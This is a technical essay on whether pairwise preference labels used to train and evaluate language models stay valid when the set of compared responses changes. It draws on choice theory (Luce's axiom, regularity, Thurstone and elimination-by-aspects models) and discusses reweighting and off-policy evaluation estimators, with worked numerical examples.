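# Whether Pairwise Preference Labels Stay Valid When the Comparison Set Changes

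## What a pairwise label records and how it is reused

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' responses. It suits tasks where nobody can define a good answer in advance but most readers can tell which of two answers is better. A judge reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one, and the developer stores the choice as a pairwise label. Developers keep using the label long after the comparison, both to train models and to assess newer ones. In doing so, they assume that the choice reflected the responses themselves, regardless of what else the judge saw.

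### From a prompt to a stored record

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tends to answer in one short sentence that he did not. GPT-4 gives the same answer and adds who he was, mentioning the Manhattan Project. Suppose an annotator compares the two answers and prefers the longer one.

Annotators often record how strongly they prefer a response, as well as which one they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for one response, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other, and an eight-point scale without a tie that Anthropic used in its early work on Claude. Developers then usually discard the strength of the preference and train on a triplet of prompt, winning response and losing response. *What Does Preference Learning Recover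 from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the same triplet. The triplet also omits the annotator's identity, the other responses on the screen, and what the annotator had read just before.

Lambert cautions that "chosen" in these datasets means only "better than the alternatives shown". In the Oppenheimer example, the rejected answer is also correct, and in other triplets the chosen answer is wrong, but less wrong than the rejected one.

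Some pairwise labels are extracted from rankings of larger sets. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) had labelers rank four to nine responses at once, then split each ranking into all the pairs it contains, so nine responses gave 36 labels. In that case the comparison set, which is everything the judge sees together when making one judgment, had nine members, while each stored record had two. The researchers noticed that pairs from one ranking are not independent. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model they were training overfitted in a single pass, so they had to keep each prompt's pairs together. An earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), compared finished models using either pairs or sets of four, apparently treating the two formats as interchangeable.

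A second annotator might also have chosen the other answer. In the OpenAI project, the labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so it makes sense to treat a label as one draw from a probability, the chance that an annotator from this pool prefers the longer Oppenheimer answer to the shorter. Whether old labels stay valid depends on whether that probability has changed, since individual labels disagree even when nothing around them has changed.

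### Three uses of the same triplets

The classic use is to fit a reward model, a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number. To get from choices to numbers, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response one score r and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

The gap between two scores equals the natural logarithm of the odds that one response beats the other. If 60% of annotators would pick the longer Oppenheimer answer, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so its score is ln(1.5), or about 0.405, higher than the shorter one's. The predictions depend only on these gaps, so adding 100 to every score changes none of them.

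Training adjusts the scores to make the logged choices as probable as possible. Each triplet adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual winner. With a score gap of 0.405, the penalty is 0.51 if the higher-scored option won and 0.92 if it lost.

A reward model of this kind scores each response separately, so the other response in a pair cannot affect the score even if it affected the annotator. The scores also predict results for pairs that nobody has judged. If the short Oppenheimer answer also scores 0.405 above a clumsier answer, the longer answer scores 0.81 above the clumsier one. Its predicted win rate is then 69%, because the odds from the two comparisons multiply.

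Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same triplets without a separate reward model. It directly trains the policy, meaning the model that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A response's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy being trained and its probability under a frozen reference copy. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy to raise the scores of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) identifies two approximations in standard RLHF: it reduces pairwise preferences to one score per response, and it relies on a reward model to score responses unlike those in its training data. According to the survey, DPO removes the second approximation but keeps the first. That seems a little generous to DPO, since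 the survey also states that the method needs logged data covering everything a policy might produce, and a policy trained on a fixed set of pairs still has to generalize beyond them.

Old labels can also be used to score a new policy. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) asks whether human feedback on one model's responses can show how well another model would do, without a new human study. Its method assumes that the human ordering depends only on which responses the judge saw, not on the order in which the model listed them. Because such a score is relative to another policy, *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) defines the quantity to estimate as a win rate against a stated reference policy. This definition does not require the Bradley–Terry model, but the logs must contain evidence about the pairs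 in question.

### What can change around a label

When someone reuses a label, either label stability or extrapolation to new pairs can fail. Label stability means that the same pair would get the same label, with the same probability, if the surrounding responses or tasks were different. Extrapolation means using labels on some pairs to predict the outcome of pairs that nobody has judged. Stability does not guarantee extrapolation. For example, if judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A in every context, their labels are perfectly stable, but no assignment of scores can reproduce them.

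The most common change is a new opponent. The longer Oppenheimer answer beat a one-liner, but a later model might produce a full page on his career. The old label still applies to the original comparison, and repeating that comparison might well give the same result. The risk is in assuming that the label also predicts the result against the full page. The answer's extra context was an advantage over the one-liner, but it would now be the shorter answer, which could help or hurt it.

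Adding a third response to the screen leaves the original pair in place, so label stability fails if the odds of choosing one Oppenheimer answer over the other change. The assumption that these odds stay the same is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Developers rely on it whenever they treat a ranking of nine responses as 36 separate pairs.

Even when the screen is the same, an annotator who has just read twenty bad answers may judge the two Oppenheimer answers differently from one who has just read twenty excellent ones. This also threatens label stability, and the stored triplet does not record what the annotator read earlier. Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labeling on a person's preferences among the field's open questions.

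Finally, the mix of logged pairs can shift because different models now supply the responses. This can cause errors in the fitted model even if every label is stable. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model amounts to minimizing the mismatch between the true win probabilities and those the scores imply, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. If one score per response can reproduce all the win probabilities, the weights don't matter, because the same scores fit every pair. Otherwise, no set of scores fits every pair, and the frequent pairs have the most influence on the result. Two old responses can then trade places in the fitted ranking because many comparisons involving other responses have been added to the log. Extrapolation to new pairs gets worse, and the prediction for the old pair can too, even though judges would still label that pair the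 same way.

### How a crowd can change when nobody in it does

A population's choices can depend on the comparison set even if every person in it is perfectly consistent, because people differ. Such dependence therefore doesn't prove that individual judges were distracted or swayed.

Xu and colleagues give an example in which the responses are guesses at someone's favorite pet. Half the population loves dogs and half loves cats, so people offered "dog" and "cat" split evenly. If "feline" is added as a third option, the dog lovers still choose "dog", but the cat lovers, who do not care which word they get, divide evenly between "cat" and "feline". The shares are then one half for "dog" and one quarter for each of the others. The odds of "dog" over "cat" have risen from 1:1 to 2:1, although no one's preferences have changed.

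The pooled result depends on whether annotators choose or rank. If they pick only their favorite of the three, the data show the odds of 2:1. If they rank all three, every dog lover places "dog" above "cat" and every cat lover does the reverse, so the pair taken from the rankings comes out even, as before. Differences between people are therefore not enough to shift the pairs that a developer extracts from full rankings. Individual judges would have to order the two options differently when the set changes.

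Even data made up entirely of two-response comparisons do not escape the problem, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show. They imagine two equally common types of annotator, each of whom follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Score for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
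| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

When the two types are pooled, response 2 beats response 1 in 50.2% of comparisons and response 3 in 52.0%, while response 1 beats response 3 in 57.5%. No single set of three scores reproduces those figures. DPO in effect ranks responses by their average win rate against opponents drawn from the log. Response 1 beats response 3 more often than response 2 does, so it gains on response 2 as response 3 becomes more common in the log. DPO ranks response 2 above response 1 when response 3 makes up 2% of the logged responses, but reverses that order when it makes up 4%. More data would not help, because the result already assumes unlimited data.

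Responses 1 and 2 are almost tied in the example, so a small shift in the mix of alternatives is enough to change their order. Shirali and colleagues say such cases are not contrived. Using scores estimated from a Pew survey question about electric cars, they also got the top answer to change, though only after a much larger shift in the mix. Data from real logs would be needed to determine how often they are close enough to such a flip.

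A typical log of preference labels also gives little evidence about why a preference changed. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) describes datasets that pool many labelers, and models each label as coming from a person who never appears again. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that the usual single Bradley–Terry fit treats disagreements between labelers as noise around a shared ranking. If "dog" starts to do better against "cat", anonymous one-off choices cannot show whether people's tastes changed or whether a population with differing tastes was shown a different set of options. Distinguishing the two requires asking the same people the same question while varying the other options.

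### Why developers reuse labels, and why it gets riskier

Fresh labels are expensive and slow to collect. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 with a data vendor, which he considers a smaller one. The vendor delivers the data over six weeks, and much of the early data will likely be thrown away. Old labels can be reused immediately at no extra cost.

In the standard procedure, people label responses from a starting model, a reward model learns from those labels, and reinforcement learning then trains the starting model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that as this training continues, the responses usually become less like the ones people judged, and their scores keep rising while the quality people see stalls or even falls.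 They show that even unlimited labels on the starting model's responses would not fix this if the reward model can only approximate human judgment, because the best approximation for the old responses is generally not the best for the new ones.

*StalePO* (2026) studies translation systems whose only available feedback is human corrections to the output of weaker, retired systems. Even the preferred texts are now worse overall than what the current model writes unaided, and standard DPO on this data brought negligible improvement. The old labels may all be correct, but they only rank one poor translation against another and don't show how either compares with a good one.

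*CroCo* (2026) reports a similar gap for pairs that simply come from a different model. Training one model on pairs generated by another produced gains of at most 1.7 points, and the results were often flat or slightly negative, whereas training on the model's own outputs brought wins in 10 of 14 settings. These results measure how useful the pairs are for training, not whether a judge would still give the same labels. The evidence on usefulness is also mixed. Lambert notes that the developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, built their pairs entirely from other models' outputs, taking the winners from a strong model and the losers from a very weak one, on the theory that the contrast matters more than the source.

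Ackermann and colleagues propose keeping the old labels and giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. The weight is the probability of the labeled pair under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Both probabilities include the chance that a judge prefers the winner to the loser, and the derivation cancels this term, which is valid only if the chance is the same in both settings. The method therefore corrects for a changed mix of pairs but assumes that the labels are stable.

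## What choice theory says about preferences that depend on the options

Since the 1920s, psychologists and economists have studied how the chance of choosing an option depends on the other options available. Their results separate several assumptions that a developer makes by fitting one score per response, and show which of them can and can't be tested with pairwise labels alone.

### Luce's axiom and the product rule

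In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a single condition on choice probabilities. Take a set of options S and a smaller set T inside it. For every option x in T, Luce's axiom requires that

P(x from S) = P(x from T) × P(any member of T from S).

Suppose 80% of judges who see three answers pick one of the two longer ones. When judges see only those two, 60% pick the longest. The axiom then implies that, with all three answers shown, 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of judges pick the longest and 32% pick the other long answer. The odds favor the longest over the other long answer by 1.5 to 1 with or without the third answer, as IIA requires. In *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues prefer the name "constant ratio rule" because writers have used "IIA" for several different conditions.

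If every option has some chance of being chosen, the axiom holds exactly when each option has a positive number v such that

P(x from S) = v_x / (sum of v over all the options in S).

With two options and v = e^r, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The product rule then takes one line to prove, as Yellott (1977), in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, shows. The odds of A over B are v_A/v_B, and v_A/v_C = (v_A/v_B) × (v_B/v_C), so

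odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C).

In logarithms, the rule requires the log-odds around any loop of comparisons, such as A to B to C and back to A, to add up to zero.

Two-option data can test the product rule but not the axiom. If S contains only A and B, the only smaller set containing A is A alone. A judge offered only A always picks it, so the axiom reduces to P(A from S) = P(A from S), which no data could contradict. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) add in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* that passing the product rule does not guarantee Luce's formula once larger sets are included. If A, B and C each win half the time against each of the others, the pairs satisfy the product rule, yet 90% of judges might pick A from all three.

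Even the product rule can be tested only when the compared pairs form a loop. Suppose judges compare A, B and C with a fourth response D, but never with each other. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm show that any win rates will then fit Luce's formula. A developer who compares every new model with one fixed baseline collects this kind of data, so a perfect fit is no evidence for the Bradley–Terry model. Having judges also choose from A, B and C together would make the formula testable. Under the formula, if A beats D more often than B does, judges must also pick A more often than B from the three.

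### Debreu's objection

The economist Gérard Debreu objected to the axiom in a 1960 review of Luce's book. His example used a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony, but most people now know the objection through Daniel McFadden's later version, which uses buses.

A traveler can go by car or by blue bus. Both take equally long, and the traveler chooses each half the time. The bus company then adds a red bus with the same route, speed and fare. The traveler doesn't care about the color, so would also split evenly between red and blue, and between red and the car. All three options therefore have the same v, and Luce's formula gives each a third. Adding a bus that differs only in color has raised the predicted chance of taking a bus from one half to two thirds. With nine colors of bus, the formula would give the car only 10%.

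Most people would expect the car to keep its half and the two buses to split the rest equally. The odds of car over blue bus would then rise from 1:1 to 2:1, violating IIA. The numbers match the "dog", "cat" and "feline" example, but here a single traveler can produce them. The pairwise choices don't reveal this violation either, since all three pairs split evenly.

Duplicates cause problems under Luce's formula only when some options have more copies than others. Yellott imagines a choice among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then among k identical copies of each. Under the formula, the total chance of choosing coffee is the same for every k. In the bus example, the total changes because only one of the two means of transport is duplicated. The same would happen on a screen with eight near-copies from one model and a single response from another.

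A second example, which Luce and his colleague Patrick Suppes credited to the statistician L. J. Savage, does show up in pairwise choices. A child choosing between a pony and a bicycle picks each half the time. A slightly better bicycle, with a speedometer, beats the plain one 99% of the time. The product rule multiplies odds of 99:1 by odds of 1:1 and predicts that the better bicycle also beats the pony 99% of the time. But a speedometer is unlikely to decide the choice between a bicycle and a pony, so the real figure is probably still close to 50%.

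Replacing the Bradley–Terry curve with another does not help. Davis-Stober and colleagues describe a weaker condition called simple scalability, which requires only that an option's chance of being chosen rise with its own score and fall with its rivals' scores. Savage's example violates this condition too. The pony and the plain bicycle tie, so under simple scalability they have the same score, and anything that beats one of them 99% of the time must beat the other as often.

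I expect Savage's case to matter more than Debreu's for stored labels, because a developer often compares a model with a lightly modified version of itself. A win over the earlier version can be nearly unanimous and still indicate very little about how the new version would do against a competitor.

### Regularity, and how bad each failure is

Debreu's traveler violates IIA but satisfies a weaker requirement, regularity, under which adding an option never raises the chance of choosing one already there. When the red bus is added, the blue bus loses share and no existing option gains. An old philosophers' joke, usually attributed to Sidney Morgenbesser, illustrates a violation of regularity. A diner offered apple or blueberry pie orders apple, then switches to blueberry on hearing that there is also cherry.

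Every random utility model obeys regularity. In such a model, each option's utility varies from one occasion to the next, the chooser takes the option with the highest utility, and the distribution of utilities does not depend on which options are available. Whenever x has the highest utility in a large set, it also has the highest utility in every subset that contains x. The probability of choosing x from the subset must therefore be at least as high as the probability of choosing it from the large set.

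Pooled choices also obey regularity if every annotator does and the same mix of annotators sees both sets, because averaging preserves the inequality. So if the mix is the same and the pooled choices violate regularity, at least one annotator must violate it too. Differences in taste alone can explain a failure of IIA, as they do for the pet lovers, but not a failure of regularity.

| Failure | What it rules out | Data that can show it |
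|---|---|---|
| IIA | One score per response that gives the right odds in every set | A loop of pairs that breaks the product rule, or a larger set |
| Regularity | Any fixed distribution of preferences, within one judge or across many | A pair and a larger set containing it |
| Intransitive cycle | Any ranking that agrees with every pairwise majority | Three pairs |

The failures get more severe from top to bottom, at least for anyone who wants a ranking. The order is not strict, because a cycle can occur without breaking regularity. Suppose three annotators rank the responses A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Regularity still holds because each annotator has a fixed ranking.

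A single judge can also produce a cycle. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that random utility cannot produce a cycle if the random part is independent and has the same distribution for every option, but can if the distributions differ. They illustrate this with four unusual dice. Each die beats the next two thirds of the time, and the last beats the first equally often.

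Regularity limits how strong a three-way cycle can be. A must beat B at least as often as judges would pick A from all three, and likewise for B against C and C against A. The shares of judges picking each option from all three add up to 1, so these win rates add up to at least 1. They also add up to at most 2, because the same argument applies to the reverse win rates (B over A, C over B and A over C). A cycle in which every win rate exceeds two thirds therefore breaks regularity too, and pairwise data alone are enough to show it.

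Failures of regularity seem to be uncommon outside the situations that researchers design to produce them. Most of the evidence comes from the attraction effect, in which adding a third option raises the share of the option it is plainly inferior to. Davis-Stober and colleagues also report broader tests. In one experiment, participants chose from all the subsets of a master list, and the results gave strong evidence against random utility for 4 of 141 people. Another experiment tested the limit on cycles and found strong evidence against it for 1 of 18 participants. Researchers can also provoke cycles. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) got people to make consistent, predictable intransitive choices under specified conditions.

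### Correlated errors: why judges separate near-copies so decisively

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that each option makes an impression on the judge equal to a fixed value u plus a random error, and that the judge picks the option with the stronger impression. If the errors are normally distributed with equal variances and a common correlation, the model gives almost the same predictions for pairs as Bradley–Terry. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, writes both models as one formula, in which the probability that A beats B is a function of the difference between their values. That function is the normal cumulative distribution function for Thurstone and the logistic one for Bradley–Terry.

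The picture changes when some pairs have more strongly correlated errors than others. Let each error have variance σ², and let the errors for A and B have correlation r. The judge compares the two impressions, so what matters is the variance of the difference:

Var(error_A − error_B) = σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2σ²(1 − r).

The chance that A beats B is therefore

P(A beats B) = Φ((u_A − u_B) / (σ√(2(1 − r)))),

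where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Relative to uncorrelated errors, the correlation multiplies the effective gap in value by 1/√(1 − r).

This multiplier has a simple interpretation. If two responses share most of their text, a judge who misreads a shared passage misjudges both by about the same amount, and the mistakes cancel. Only the parts that differ can still produce an error in the comparison. Here is the effect on a gap in value that would give a 60% win rate with uncorrelated errors:

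| Correlation r | Multiplier | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 64% |
| 0.75 | 2.00 | 69% |
| 0.9 | 3.16 | 79% |
| 0.99 | 10.00 | 99% |

Suppose a developer edits response A into A′, and the error terms for the two responses have a correlation of 0.9. Judges prefer A′ to A 79% of the time, and an unrelated response B ties with A. The product rule predicts that A′ will also beat B 79% of the time, but the true figure is 60% because the errors for A′ and B are uncorrelated. The old labels are all accurate, and the mistake is to interpret a decisive win over a near-copy as a large gap in value. Votes on public leaderboards can be used to estimate how much correlated errors magnify the apparent gaps between related models.

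Correlated errors distort the fit only when the correlation differs between pairs of options. If it is the same for every pair, the shared part of the error adds the same amount to every option and cancels out of every comparison. The result is a model with independent errors and a different scale, so no choice data could reveal the correlation, as Yellott shows.

Correlated errors are also a fairly mild form of dependence. Thurstone's model is a random utility model whatever the correlations, so it always satisfies regularity. The difference between two normal errors is symmetric around zero, so the option with the higher value wins more than half of its comparisons with the other, and majorities never form a cycle.

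### Judges who compare only what differs

Thurstone's judge forms an overall impression of each option. Amos Tversky proposed a different process in *Elimination by aspects* (1972). Each option is a collection of aspects, and each aspect has a weight. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with heavier aspects more likely, and discards every option that lacks it. The chooser repeats this until one option is left. Aspects that all the remaining options share don't affect the choice because they can't eliminate anything.

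In the bus example, the aspects "car" and "bus" have equal weight. Half the time the chooser selects "car", which leaves only the car. Otherwise both buses remain, and because they differ only in color, each is chosen half of those times. The car is therefore chosen with probability one half and each bus with probability one quarter, as critics of the axiom such as Debreu would expect.

Near-copies follow the same pattern as in Savage's example, but more sharply. *Heuristic Choice Models*, a set of lecture slides, compares a trip to Paris, a trip to Rome, and the Paris trip plus a dollar. Paris and Rome each have a weight of 1,000, and the dollar has a weight of 1. The two Paris trips differ only by the dollar, so the trip with the dollar always wins. Against Rome, it wins 1,001 times out of 2,001, barely more than half.

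Elimination by aspects is equivalent to a random utility model, as Davis-Stober and colleagues note, even though it describes a very different process. It therefore also obeys regularity. Some standard remedies for the bus problem are special cases of elimination by aspects. *EBA Nested Logit Models* shows this for the nested logit, which Bierlaire introduces with the bus example in *Nested logit*.

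Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, allow larger departures. Each option has a score on several features, and each feature has a fixed weight. When judges compare two options, they use only the features on which those two differ most. To get the log-odds that A beats B, the model multiplies A's advantage on each of these features by the feature's weight and adds the results. If judges used every feature for every pair, this would be an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

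In this example, three answers to the Oppenheimer question have invented scores on three features. Each feature has a weight of 0.5, and judges use only the feature with the largest difference.

| | Background | Organization | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a full page | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| B: a tidy paragraph | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| C: a one-liner | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A and B differ most on background, by 3 points, so A wins with log-odds of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, or 82% of the time. B and C differ most on organization, also by 3 points, so B wins 82% of the time. A and C differ most on brevity, by 4 points, and C wins 88% of the time. A judge who took everything into account would rank them A, B, C, but the pairwise majorities form a cycle. The win rates around the cycle add up to 2.52, and no random utility model can produce a sum above 2.

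Each pair in this example always draws attention to the same feature, so the labels are stable, but they poorly predict preferences for any pair outside the log.

Bower and Balzano use data from an experiment in which Aaron Kaufman and colleagues asked people which of two legislative districts looked more compact. District A beat B every time, B beat C 67% of the time, and A beat C only 70% of the time. The majorities agree on a ranking, but under simple scalability A should beat C at least as often as it beats B, whatever the curve. One explanation is that A's outline differs conspicuously from the other two, while B and C look so alike that people have to weigh everything. That explanation seems incomplete to me, since the same conspicuous difference gave a unanimous result against B and a much weaker one against C.

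Bower and Balzano also assume that people who rank all the items at once use every feature. If so, ranking nine responses together should give better labels than the 36 separate pairwise comparisons. This assumption simplifies the model, but judges would need a lot of patience to consider every feature of all nine responses.

### Limited attention

Judges may also miss a difference altogether. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a choice as

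log-odds = default + attention × difference in value.

The difference in value is the one a judge would find after careful thought. The attention term measures how much that difference affects the label, and the default covers influences such as the order of the responses. A 50–50 split can then mean that the responses are about equally good, or that one is much better for a reason few judges notice. Bradley–Terry treats both cases as a small gap in score. More labels of the same kind will not distinguish the two cases, because we can estimate only the product of attention and the difference in value from them, and only if we know the default.

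If attention is equal for all pairs and there is no default, limited attention only rescales the scores. Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when every majority is right, as Xing shows with a three-item example. For illustration, suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. Judges barely notice what makes A better, so A beats each of B and C only 52.5% of the time. The difference between B and C is obvious, so B beats C 62.2% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons per pair, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the responses by their average win rate. The average is 52.5% for A and 54.9% for B, so B ranks first even though most judges prefer A to B.

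Inattention also makes labels less informative. In Xing's analysis, the number of labels needed to establish which of two responses is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so halving attention quadruples the number.

If a third response takes up part of a judge's time, the judge may pay less attention to the original pair, and label stability fails too. Larger sets therefore may not always give better labels. Whether regularity also fails depends on how people combine what they notice. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, compare two rules for judges who attend to some attributes more than others. The first rule credits an option only for the attributes on which it ranks first, and multiplies the attention terms together. With the attributes held fixed, this rule satisfies regularity. The second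 rule averages attention across attributes and credits an option for its full rank on each one. Adding a poor option changes those ranks even if nobody wants it, which can reverse the choice between two existing options and produce the attraction effect.

### When the other options carry information

All of these mechanisms make dependence on the set look like a limitation of the judge, and economists have often viewed violations of IIA the same way. In *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) prove that choices satisfy Luce's axiom exactly when people choose from the options ranked best by some consistent preference, and chance only breaks ties, in a consistent way.

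The economist Amartya Sen argued that a reasonable person can violate such conditions, because the menu can be informative. In his example, a guest may take an apple from a basket or leave it. If there is only one apple, the guest leaves it to avoid being greedy. If there is a second apple, the guest takes the first. Adding an option has made an existing one more attractive, which violates regularity.

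Judges can learn from language model responses in the same way. Suppose response A solves an arithmetic problem fluently but makes a mistake in the third line, while C is terse but correct. Few judges check the third line, so 70% prefer A to C. Now add B, which works through that line in full and makes A's mistake obvious. Perhaps 55% of judges now pick B, 35% pick C and 10% pick A. Because judges learned of the mistake from B, the odds of A over C have fallen from 7:3 to 2:7, and C's share has risen from 30% to 35%, which violates regularity.

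Pairwise comparisons alone can also show this dependence on the options. Judges prefer B to A because B exposes the slip in A, but when A is shown with C, nothing on the screen exposes the slip, so they prefer A. If they also prefer C to B because C is shorter, their preferences form a cycle, even though their only lapse in reasoning was not checking every line.

A defender of IIA can reply that the options were never the same, because taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, and that the judges wanted a correct solution all along. This reply is consistent with a fixed underlying preference, but a reward model learns from the recorded choices, which did change. The label for A over C might be stable and still be wrong by the judges' own standards. A developer who later collects the three-way comparison should therefore trust the newer result over the old label.

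## Estimating a new model's quality from old comparisons

A developer with a new model usually has only judgments of older models and does not want to pay for more. Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well a new policy would do from data collected on another policy, and Bhargava and colleagues worked out in 2024 how to do it with preference labels. Their estimators differ in how they account for the difference between the pairs that judges saw and the pairs that the new policy would produce, so they rely on different assumptions about judges.

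### What the estimate measures

In this setup, a policy answers a prompt with a list of K different responses. It draws the first according to its probabilities, the second from those that remain, and so on. A judge then ranks the K responses by preference. The policy scores 1 if the judge ranks its first draw highest, and 0 otherwise. A policy's value is its average score over the prompts. With K = 2, this is the probability that judges prefer the policy's first draw to its second.

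Both responses in the pair come from the policy under evaluation, so changing the policy also changes what its responses are compared against. This makes the value an odd measure of quality. Suppose one policy splits its probability evenly between two excellent answers. Each is equally likely to come first, so the value is exactly 50%, whatever the judges prefer. A second policy gives a poor answer 90% of the time and a terrible one 10% of the time, and judges prefer the poor one in 95% of comparisons. Its value is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%. A policy gets a high value by putting most of its probability on the better of its own responses, even if they are all bad. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) accordingly describes this line of work as evaluating rankings more than the quality of what a model writes.

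They instead define a model's value as its win rate against a fixed pool of other models. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does much the same with a single reference policy. Under either definition, the policy with two excellent answers would score far higher. Most developers who ask whether a new model is better probably mean something like this. The same estimators work for both kinds of value, with small changes.

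### The direct method

The direct method first fits scores to the logged judgments. For pairs, it fits the Bradley–Terry model, as is common in reward modeling. For longer lists, Bhargava and colleagues use its extension, the Plackett–Luce model, in which a judge picks a favorite by Luce's formula, then repeatedly picks the best of the remaining responses using the same formula and scores. The new policy then generates lists of responses to the logged prompts. The fitted model predicts the probability that judges would favor the first response in each list, and the average of these predictions is the estimate.

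With this method, the developer only has to sample from the new policy and can ignore how probable the old responses were. But it needs the strongest assumption about judges. A single score per response must predict their choices, even for pairs nobody has judged, which may be most of the pairs the new policy produces. With lists of three or more, judges must also obey IIA, because the method uses the same scores to model the choice from K responses, then from the remaining K − 1, and so on.

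The fitted scores can also be wrong because the model fitting them has seen few responses like the new ones. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem at Meta, where the responses are ads and the labels are clicks. The paper points out that errors that differ between candidate policies can put the wrong one on top, while an error they all share has little effect on the ranking. Its remedy, like that of Ackermann and colleagues, gives extra weight to logged cases that the new policies would be likely to produce. Both methods assume stable labels, which here means that a given ad shown to a given user must draw clicks at the same rate as before.

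### Weighting the old labels

Inverse propensity scoring does without a model of the judges. A propensity is the probability that a policy produces a particular list, and each logged list counts in proportion to the ratio of two propensities:

estimate = average of (new policy's probability of the list / old policy's probability of the list) × score,

where the score is 1 if the judge's favorite was the first response in the list and 0 if not. A list that is three times as likely under the new policy counts three times. The weights turn an average over the old policy's lists into an average over the new policy's, so the estimate is correct on average as long as judges would treat a given list the same way whichever policy produced it. That is label stability. Nothing else about the judges matters. Their preferences can run in a cycle, and the order of the responses on the screen can sway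 them, because the method only ever reuses a judgment for the same responses in the same order.

Reweighting requires overlap, meaning that every list the new policy would produce must have had some chance of appearing in the log. Even with overlap, the weights can vary greatly. Seven responses can be ordered in 5,040 ways, and a log of a few thousand judgments will miss many of them.

Bhargava and colleagues therefore weight sets of responses. The judge's ranking identifies the favorite in each set, so the developer can calculate how often the new policy would have put that favorite first, without needing a list that happens to begin with it.

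Suppose the old policy gave A, B and C a third of the time each, and the new policy gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. The new policy produces the list "A then B" with probability 0.6 × (0.2/0.4) = 0.3 and "B then A" with probability 0.2 × (0.6/0.8) = 0.15. The old policy produced each list with probability 1/6, so their weights are 1.8 and 0.9. As a set, A and B have probability 0.45 under the new policy and 1/3 under the old, for a weight of 1.35. Given that set, the new policy puts A first two thirds of the time (0.3/0.45), so a judgment in favor of A contributes 1.35 × 2/3 = 0.9.

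| Order in the log | Judge's favorite | Contribution, weighting by lists | Contribution, weighting by sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| B, A | A | 0 | 0.9 |
| A, B | B | 0 | 0.45 |
| B, A | B | 0.9 | 0.45 |

Both orders are equally common in the log, so the two methods agree on average. Weighting by sets removes the noise that came from the order of the draw. When judges rank every possible response, there is only one set and its weight is 1, so weighting adds no noise.

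The published formula contains an error. Bhargava and colleagues calculate the chance that A comes first by dividing the new policy's probability for A by its total for A and B, which gives 0.6/0.8 = 3/4 here. Their own rule for drawing lists gives 2/3. The two calculations always agree when judges rank every possible response, but they generally differ for smaller sets, where the published estimator is therefore not exactly unbiased. Adding up the probabilities of the individual orderings, as in the example above, corrects the error.

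Weighting by sets also requires judges to ignore the order in which the policy listed the responses. Bhargava and colleagues justify this assumption with the Plackett–Luce model, but their derivation uses nothing else from that model. The method does not need IIA or the product rule because it never uses judgments of one set to predict judgments of another. That no longer holds if a developer splits larger rankings into pairs before weighting them.

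### Combining the two

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method's answer and corrects it with whatever the log can show about its mistakes:

estimate = direct method + average of weight × (observed score − predicted score).

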